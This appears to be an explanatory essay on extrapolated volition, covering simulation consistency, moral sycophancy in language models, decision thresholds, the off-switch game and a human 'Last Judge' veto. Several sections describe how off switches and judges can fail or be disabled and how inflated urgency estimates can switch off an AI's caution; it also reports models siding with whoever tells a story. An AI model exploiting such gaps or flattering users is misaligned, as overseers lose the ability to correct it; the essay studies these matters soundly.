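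Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25% to 58% for the smallest, from 54% to 74% for the middle one and from 41% to 59% for the largest. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the score of one version of GLM-4.5 from 80% to 71%.

The average also varied by subject. With reasoning on, it was 89% for statements about life and species but 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, although the two subjects had only four and three statements respectively. If the same holds for a simulated Fred, some of his apparent muddle about freedom could come from other people's disagreements, and better data about Fred wouldn't necessarily remove it.

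### Consistent answers that are no better

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how variation can fall without any improvement in judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and had a small language model argue each one from five ethical theories. The model wrote eight arguments for each pairing of dilemma and theory, then judged them in pairs. Training rewarded it for the arguments it judged better, on the premise that arguing well would help it judge well.

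The researchers then tested the model on questions from outside its training. In ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the two options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% after training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
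| Accepts the assumptions in the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The researchers call it moral sycophancy when a model sides with whoever tells the story. The model sides with Fred when Fred describes his quarrel with Steve, but with Steve when Steve describes the same quarrel. Training barely changed this, and it made the model slightly worse at interpreting fables, the only one of these tests with clear right answers.

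Training did change the style of the answers. The model used "must" and "should" more often and weighed fewer reasons on the other side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model whose reward depends on reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the question. The new consistency didn't extend to other tasks. When the trained model had to judge which of two human-written arguments was better, reversing their order changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The researchers trained only one small model, once for each version of the method, so the exact figures may not generalize, but the same pattern appeared in all three versions.

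Without training, putting four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt reduced the flips to 2.1%, and four arbitrary examples reduced them to 4.3%. The chosen examples also reduced sycophancy to 26.8%, but with them the model accepted the user's assumptions in 29% of cases and called 32 of 587 easy scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

If a question has a right answer and a model gives opposite verdicts when the options change places, one of the verdicts must be wrong. If all the questions have right answers, a flip rate of 14.3% therefore means that at least about 7% of the verdicts are wrong, and a rate of 6.6% means that at least about 3% are. The flip rate sets no maximum on the share of wrong verdicts, because a model can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

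This matters most when someone uses consistency to choose a procedure. Suppose a team has twenty simulators of Fred, with flip rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 20%, and the rates are unrelated to how accurately each one predicts him. If the team chooses the most consistent simulator, it will report a flip rate of 1% instead of the average of 10.5%, but that simulator's answer is no more likely to be right than the others'. A simulator that always replied that Fred objects to the cages would have a flip rate of zero, so the team would choose it over all twenty. Yudkowsky's limit on the number of procedures a team may try reduces this problem, but it can't help if someone has already trained the simulator to be consistent.

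The team should therefore use separate tests for choosing and for checking. It should also include changes that ought to alter the answer. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes work by Schröder and colleagues in which small changes of wording gave moral scenarios a different meaning. People changed their ratings, but language models often gave nearly the same ratings as before. If the team tells a simulated Fred that a chimpanzee is in a cage for only two days while a vet treats its broken leg, and his objection is just as strong as before, his stability across other runs is no reason for confidence.

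### Simulated people who vary too little

If an AI used a language model to simulate Fred, the spread it measured would depend on how well the model imitates him. Researchers have tested this kind of imitation with "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a digital twin of each participant by giving a language model the person's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, economic preferences and reasoning. They gave the people and their twins the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close a twin's answer was to the person's on the question's scale. The twins scored 0.748, random answers 0.629, and the same model with no information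 about the person 0.734. Twins given only fourteen facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, so the hundreds of further answers barely improved accuracy.

Accuracy can look high just because most people give similar answers. A better test of how well the twins capture individual differences is whether people who score higher on a question have twins who also score higher. The average correlation was about 0.20, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance between people. The twins were more useful for estimating averages, with about the same error as asking ten randomly chosen people.

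The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) likewise reports that simulated survey respondents give a narrower range of answers than real people, and that their answers fit together too neatly. An AI that used such respondents to simulate humanity could find more agreement and less muddle than real people have, which would make the results look better than they are. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) adds that simulated individuals often stay close to the average person or to the model's own default, and that a low average error doesn't show that a model represents any one person accurately.

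A thousand simulated Freds might agree because they are all the same generic person. A simple check is to give the simulator Steve's records instead of Fred's. If hardly any answers change, we can learn very little about Fred from a small spread.

The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. Cummins simulated 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, using nine models and varying the settings for randomness or reasoning, the amount of information about each person, and how the questions were presented. Cummins checked whether each version ranked the people correctly, reproduced the spread of their answers, and found the right correlation between the questionnaires. The versions differed substantially on all three, and those that did well on one often did badly on another, so no single version was best.

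Cummins repeated part of a well-known study that had found a good match between simulated and real answers. Across 66 alternative versions of the simulation, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the version chosen, a researcher could have defensibly reported that the simulation worked well or that it hardly worked at all.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of a European survey on attitudes to AI. On the broader questions, several models put age and education groups in mostly the right order, but their answers matched the real ones only partially, and how well depended on which property the researchers checked. An AI might use a simulation like this to learn which groups are more favorable to a proposal, but the simulation wouldn't be a reliable guide to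 what any one member wants.

All these researchers could compare their simulations with real answers. An AI could likewise compare its simulations of Fred with what he thinks today, and discard the ones that get him wrong. But several simulations could pass this test and still differ on what he would think in fifty years. The AI should keep all of these in its ensemble and count their differences as part of its uncertainty about Fred, even though the differences come from the simulators.

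## How much variation should stop an AI from acting

An AI that knows how often its runs disagree about the cages, and why, still has to decide whether to open them. Agreement in 75% of runs might be enough for choosing a pizza topping but far too little for an action that nobody could undo. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay gives only qualitative rules for this decision, with no figure for how much variation is too much.

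### The rules of 2004

Yudkowsky used "influence" for what the AI does to pursue goals on which people's extrapolated volitions cohere. Preventing something requires less influence than bringing something about, so it also requires less consensus. Weak agreement is enough if the AI only has to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, and the warning against those futures may come from very distant future selves, but steering humanity into a narrow range requires strong agreement.

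He didn't say how to measure narrowness, but bits of influence would work. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Ruling out one of them takes log₂(1,000/999), or about 0.0014 bits, while ruling out all but one takes about 10 bits. This measure also gives the same result whether an act is described as prevention or as steering. For example, "preventing cages" and "making everyone free their chimpanzees" are the same policy, which takes 1 bit under either description if half of the futures contain cages.

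Spread, muddle and distance also weaken the case for an action faster than the case against one. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 80% sure that the people we would become after an extremely long extrapolation would treasure cheesecake, but nobody today could follow their reasons. He thought this might not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

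When the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open and wait. If spread and muddle make the system too chaotic, a young AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

These ways of declining have very different consequences. Leaving the question of the cages pending affects only the chimpanzees and their owners, while a shutdown also ends any help that everybody wanted. Yudkowsky didn't say which response fits which case, but Arbital's treatment of pizza toppings and paperclips suggests an answer. Disagreement about toppings would never justify a shutdown, because the AI can ignore it and act on the rest, but disagreement about the paperclips would, because someone then has to rethink the procedure.

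Arbital also treats disagreement as a weaker reason for inaction than the 2004 essay does. If two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind, it should look for a kind both like. Failing that, it should toss a coin or do something similar to decide whose preference wins, then choose a kind that person likes and the other doesn't much mind. An AI that brought nothing because the two disagreed would misunderstand what it means to help.

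Yudkowsky soon had doubts about his rules. Suppose the AI may make a major change only if 90% of people's volitions agree, but only 80% would prefer a better extrapolation procedure than the one the programmers wrote. The rule would then block the better procedure. He wanted compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because people who must compromise on how to stop compromising will hardly ever stop. He therefore moved the rules about coherence and influence out of the core of the proposal, to wherever they wouldn't block better ones. Any threshold faces this difficulty. Replacing the procedure most needs a high threshold, because everything later depends on it, but it is also the change that a high threshold can do the most harm by preventing.

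### Deriving a threshold

Suppose an act gains 1 if Fred's extrapolated volition endorses it and loses *L* if it doesn't. Waiting costs *c*, perhaps because the chimpanzees stay in their cages. If the probability of endorsement is *p*, acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and waiting is worth −*c*, so acting is better when

*p* > (*L* − *c*) / (1 + *L*)

| Loss if not endorsed (*L*) | Waiting is free | Waiting costs 1 | Waiting costs 2 |
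|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Always act |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the earlier example with eight combinations of settings, Fred favored release in six. Suppose we treat this for now as a probability of 0.75 and let *L* be 9. If waiting causes no loss, the threshold is 0.9 and the AI should leave the cages shut, since opening them is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 on average. If waiting causes a loss of 2, the threshold falls to 0.7 and the AI should open them, even though Fred's answers are the same. The decision reverses when the loss from waiting is 1.5, so it depends on that loss as well as on how well the runs agree.

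By the same inequality, a small minority of runs can stop an act. If waiting loses nothing, a 10% chance of serious regret is enough when *L* is 9, and a 1% chance is enough when *L* is 99. The AI therefore doesn't need a special rule that "no" is stronger than "yes", because the stakes often produce that result. A ban on destroying cheesecakes does very little harm if it turns out to be pointless. If the loss is 0.1, the threshold for imposing it is only about 9%.

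But preventing something isn't always the safer choice. Wrongly stopping a vaccination campaign could do enormous harm, yet an AI that followed the 2004 rule literally might stop one on weak agreement, because stopping it counts as prevention.

The formula conflicts more sharply with Yudkowsky's view on encouraging cheesecake. If endorsement is worth *G* instead of 1, the threshold becomes (*L* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). Suppose the distant selves value cheesecake at *G* = 100, the loss *L* is 9, and waiting does no harm (*c* = 0). The threshold is then about 8%. An 80% probability of endorsement far exceeds it, so the formula implies that the AI should fill people's lives with cheesecake.

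Cutting the 80% to 30% wouldn't change the decision, even though a long extrapolation has many steps that could go wrong. A better objection is that the 100 comes from a mind that nobody understands and may not be on the same scale as the losses of people alive today. Yudkowsky's further objection was that he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition only for a comprehensible reason, since otherwise he would find it hard to remember why he cared. If people do value understanding what happens to them, the AI should count the loss of that understanding in *L*, and a large enough *L* would block the cheesecake.

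### Whether variation matters at all

The formula has no term for variation. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same variance, 0.1875, but usually call for opposite decisions. An AI that maximizes expected value is likewise indifferent between an act that scores 5 in every run and one that scores 10 in half the runs and 0 in the rest.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that is unsure which values are right, and can't learn more about them, can behave exactly as if it were sure of their average. For such an agent, variation between runs is not in itself a reason for caution. It matters only if some runs contain large losses, which belong in *L*, or if the AI could learn more before acting.

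The formula also treats the share of runs as a probability. That is reasonable if the runs differ because the AI doesn't know which box holds the diamond, but not if they differ in the order of arguments or the length of reflection, which have no true value to discover.

Averaging over such settings needs a separate defense. One is that there is a correct idealization but we are unsure which it is, so we weight each setting by our confidence in it. That defense fails if there is no principled way to choose an idealization, as some philosophers suspect. Another is that the weights are a kind of vote, with each setting getting a share of the influence because some people favor it. This is fair to those people, but it makes the result partly a compromise between other people's opinions about Fred.

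The weights given to different conditions of reflection can determine whether the AI should act. Fred opposed release only when he reflected in company and heard the case for cages first. Suppose he hears that case first in half of the runs in company. If 90% of all runs put him in company, he favors release in 55% of all runs, and the AI should wait even if waiting carries a penalty of 2. If only 10% put him in company, he favors release in 95%, and the AI should open the cages even if waiting carries no penalty.

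### Unanimity, supermajorities and regret

Some decision rules don't use averages. Suppose ten reasonable procedures score three options for the chimpanzees. Eight favor release, and the other two give Fred a vivid sense of how chimpanzees raised in captivity starve in the wild.

| Option | Score under eight procedures | Score under the other two | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −20 | 4 | 30 |
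| Reserves | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Cages | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A three-quarters majority rule would choose release, since 80% of the procedures rank it first, and would ignore how badly the other two rate it. A rule of least worst regret would choose reserves, because no procedure rates them more than 6 points below its favorite. The average also favors reserves. But if only one procedure in a thousand held the minority view, the average would favor release (9.97 to about 8.0), while the regret rule would still choose reserves because the worst regrets would not change. The regret rule makes sense when avoiding a single disaster matters more than anything else, but it also lets one badly designed procedure override all the others.

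Under a unanimity rule, the AI prefers one option to another only if every procedure ranks it higher. Eight of the ten procedures rank release above reserves and reserves above cages, and the other two rank them in the opposite order. The rankings differ on every pair, so the AI has no preference among the three options.

If an AI acts only when every extrapolation procedure approves, adding procedures can only make it act less often. If each of a hundred procedures independently has a 3% chance of rejecting a harmless action, all hundred will approve it only about 5% of the time. A comment in the forum discussion *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes the equivalent point about probabilities: if a person acts only when all the probability functions they admit agree, admitting more functions can only remove preferences. The commenter would admit no function that is less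 plausible than another available one. For an AI, that would mean requiring unanimity only within a small core set of procedures, though somebody would still have to judge which ones are plausible.

An AI that acts only when all ten procedures agree leaves the chimpanzees in their cages, even though eight of the procedures rank that option last. The procedures don't unanimously favor the cages either, but a unanimity rule keeps the status quo whenever they disagree.

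Yudkowsky suggested a milder alternative in his answers to readers. He guessed that people would want emergency help from the AI, and that it should therefore choose something good enough across the range of possible volitions instead of guessing what is best. If a score of at least 4 is good enough, reserves are acceptable under all ten procedures, even though none ranks reserves first. Requiring every procedure to rate an option acceptable, rather than best, therefore lets the AI act in this case. But if the threshold were 5, reserves would fail too, so someone must still choose a number for this rule, as for the others.

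For most decisions, this is probably the best of these rules, combined with a check on the average loss. A strict unanimity rule is better reserved for irreversible acts, where inaction is easier to justify.

### Asking someone instead

Besides acting or waiting, the AI can ask a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this choice in a simple game. A robot doesn't know an act's value to a human. It can carry out the act, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the act and let the human decide. The human knows the act's value but can't write it down for the robot. If the human always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

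Opening Fred's cages has a 75% chance of gaining 1 and a 25% chance of losing 9, so its expected value is −1.5. If waiting does no harm, doing nothing is worth 0. Asking someone who knows is worth 0.75, because that person allows the good act and stops the bad one. Asking is still the best choice if doing nothing is worth −2. A refusal then leaves the chimpanzees in their cages, so asking is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, compared with −1.5 for opening the cages and −2 for doing nothing. In that case, the AI should ask unless asking reduces the expected value by more than 1.75.

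For an AI that maximizes expected value, variation in what an act might be worth is a better reason to ask first than to do nothing. If the act is certain to be worth 0.5, asking adds nothing. If it is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −0.5, the average is still 0.5, but asking adds 0.25 because the AI can avoid the loss. If it is equally likely to be worth 5.5 or −4.5, asking adds 2.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when a robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, with the robot gaining more from letting the human decide as its uncertainty grows.

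The benefit depends on whom the AI asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalized the calculation to any beliefs and any rate of human error. If a person judges correctly with probability *r*, whether the act is good or bad, then asking them about the cages is worth

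0.75*r* − 2.25(1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 2.25

when waiting is free. This is 0.45 for someone who is right 90% of the time and zero for someone who is right 75% of the time. Below that, the AI does better to leave the cages shut without asking. And an answer that has no connection with the act's value, like a coin toss, can never do better than the AI's own best choice.

Both papers assume that the human knows the act's value. That assumption is weak for extrapolated volition because today's Fred doesn't know what he would want after fifty years. His answer may also depend on the question's wording, just as the philosophers' answers depended on whether the question described a disaster program's results as deaths or as lives saved. Whoever wrote the question would then have more influence over the answer than Fred.

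Whom the AI should ask depends on why the runs differ. Yudkowsky's AI would call a programmer, who can tell whether the procedure has a fault. Fred can say whether he wants his fifty-year self to decide for him. If the runs differ because of a contested setting, nobody knows the answer, so the AI would ask the public in order to make the choice legitimate. If they differ because of a coin that Fred hasn't tossed yet, nobody can tell the AI how it will land.

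### Programs that may decline to answer

Machine learning researchers have a precise version of the rule about not guessing, called Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. It applies to a program that sorts cases into classes and receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, none for a right one, and a separate penalty for declining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the program should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 minus the penalty for declining.

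With two classes and a penalty of 0.2 for declining, the program answers "yes" above a probability of 0.8, answers "no" below 0.2, and declines in between. It would therefore decline if the probability that Fred favors release were 0.75. With a penalty of 0.3, it would decline only between 0.3 and 0.7, so it would answer "yes" in Fred's case. This rule counts a wrong "no" as an error, whereas the threshold for acting counted it only through the loss from waiting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a penalty of 0.2, a program only needs to establish that the probability exceeds 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. An AI could therefore stop making runs as soon as it was confident that *p* lay on one side of the threshold.

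In practice, people struggle to supply the numbers that Chow's rule needs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *MOBA* (2019) also says the costs are usually unknown. In its approach, someone limits how often the program may decline, and the program does as well as it can within that limit. A limit is easier to set than a cost, and it would suit an AI that makes thousands of small decisions for Fred. It doesn't help with a single decision about humanity's future, because the AI would decline either 0% or 100% of the time.

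### Looking for better options

An AI that has declined to act can use the time to look for an option the runs agree on. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a mathematical argument for doing so. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Both can get what they want once they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

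London and Mohseni model a closer look at an option as dividing it into more specific versions. Suppose the AI values "move the chimpanzees to a reserve" at 5, and thinks that a closer look would reveal two kinds of reserve, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. Without the closer look, it would be equally likely to get either. The average is still 5, but the AI can now choose the one worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has a positive expected value if the agent thinks the versions might differ in value and its present valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after the closer look.

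One stopping rule applies when each round of reflection has the same cost and is worth less than the last. The AI should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If successive rounds are worth 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and each costs 1, the AI should stop after two, with a net gain of 2.5.

London and Mohseni discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi, who allows for people who can't settle how much each of their values should count. Such a person considers every possible weighting, keeps the options that pass under some of them, and uses further values to choose among those. London and Mohseni add that a closer look may reveal an option that is at least as good as every other on each value and better on one. That option is best under any weighting, so the person doesn't need to settle the weights.

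For the chimpanzees, this could be a large island where they live freely and keepers feed them. If the eight procedures and the two dissenting ones all rate the island at 10, it wins or ties under every procedure, and even a unanimity rule would let the AI act. The theorem shows only that finding such an option is possible if the agent isn't already certain that none exists. It doesn't establish how often a search succeeds.

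London and Mohseni explicitly exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences, and model only a more precise understanding of commitments the person already has. Their theorem therefore covers Fred looking more closely at reserves, but not fifty years of extrapolation that turn him into someone with different values. An AI can rely on the theorem when it searches for better options on Fred's behalf, but not as evidence that a longer extrapolation is always better.

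### Who chooses the numbers

Somebody has to set *L*, *c* and the weights on the procedures. With *p* at 0.75 and nothing lost by waiting, the AI acts if *L* is below 3 and waits if it is above, so whoever chooses *L* decides what happens to the cages. The programmers are an obvious choice, but they should fix the numbers for each class of decision before they see the runs, as they would the list of options. They should also publish the range of *L* and *c* over which the decision would stay the same.

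The AI could also take its numbers for how bad a mistake would be from the extrapolated people themselves, which is closer to the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal. But they will disagree about these numbers, perhaps most on the questions where the numbers matter. If the Fred who objects to cages rates the harm of wrongly opening them at 1, and the Fred who approves of cages rates it at 20, the average is 10.5 and the most cautious choice is 20. Someone has to choose between these, so the procedure would have to start from a rule that no extrapolated person had approved. Numbers that present-day people would accept after a public argument are a more practical starting point, though people may come to regret them.

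### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky added a human check that doesn't depend on these numbers. A Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. The programmers may stop the AI but may not adjust its results. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the finished theory would need a judge, and thought setting one up safely would be difficult.

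The judge's task is hard because some good futures would horrify us. Yudkowsky imagined a judge who sees parents weeping because their infants have gone off to become something other than human, along with wise philosophical arguments for letting them go. Given ten such questions, he expected to get some wrong.

A fallible judge could still help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of the outcomes that a team's procedure could produce are terrible. The judge stops 80% of those, but also stops 30% of the good ones out of shock. About 3% of the outcomes the judge approves are then terrible. If a good outcome gains 1 and a terrible one loses 9, running the AI is worth 0 on average without the judge and 0.45 with the judge.

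A judge helps much less if the method is poor. If 90% of the possible outcomes are terrible, 72% of the approved ones are too. Repeated failures matter because they suggest the method is poor. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries to define CEV, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. After that many failures, the team should be more doubtful of its method than reassured by the approval.

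Looking at the outcome also tempts people to override it. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who looked at the result of their CEV might find no glorious deaths in battle and reject it. If they refused on principle to look, an unforeseen fault might turn their world into paperclips. The suggested compromise is one volunteer who looks and can report only a 1 or a 0, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

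Arbital also describes a check that needs no living judge. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors and lets them accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely. Because there are only three possible outcomes, the contributors have at most about 1.6 bits of influence.

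However, the contributors' vote is also an extrapolation, and it might depend on how long they reflect as much as Fred's view of the cages does. The AI should run the vote under the same range of settings as everything else. If the vote is yes after ten years of reflection and no after fifty, the check is inconclusive.

The LessWrong post *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* extends this worry to an off switch held by an extrapolated person. It argues that there are very many ways to map a person to another mind, none of them objectively correct. In one scenario, a mistaken assumption about what minds are leads the procedure to extrapolate something not quite human. The resulting mind understands this, feels uneasy about vetoing anything humans have started, and approves a terrible plan that the original person would have hated.

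The post also criticizes a safeguard that requires the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it. This requirement favors minds that simply endorse themselves, and it excludes minds that have noticed a flaw in the procedure. If the AI's goal rests on the same flawed assumption as the procedure, the safeguard removes the minds that could have caught the error.

Three of the post's objections also apply to living judges. The switch may fail to work, reckless people may remove it, or sensible people may disable it because it keeps stopping the project and they fear that a rival will launch something worse. The post doesn't oppose having a switch, but it compares relying on one to trusting a seatbelt to prevent all injuries.

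### Doing nothing is also a choice

Yudkowsky wrote that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, anyone can say no and humanity will be no worse off than before. That is true only if nothing else makes humanity worse off in the meantime. In the same essay, he predicts that someone else's careless AI will destroy the world unless a careful one comes first. If he is right, the harm from refusing is enormous.

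Under the threshold formula, if waiting is as bad as a mistake, the threshold falls to zero, and the AI should act however unlikely it is that anyone would endorse the act. Anyone who can convince the AI or its programmers that delay would be a catastrophe can therefore switch off its caution completely. So estimates of *c* deserve at least as much suspicion as estimates of *p*, particularly when they come from people who want to go ahead. The AI should vary *c* between runs like any other uncertain number. In an emergency, it should first look for a smaller act that removes the danger and leaves the rest of the future undecided.

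How bad it is to wait also depends on what people can do without the AI. If the AI leaves the cages shut, Fred and his neighbors can still argue about them and open them next year, so the decision stays with them. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and only the AI can deflect it, refusing to act decides the matter for everyone.
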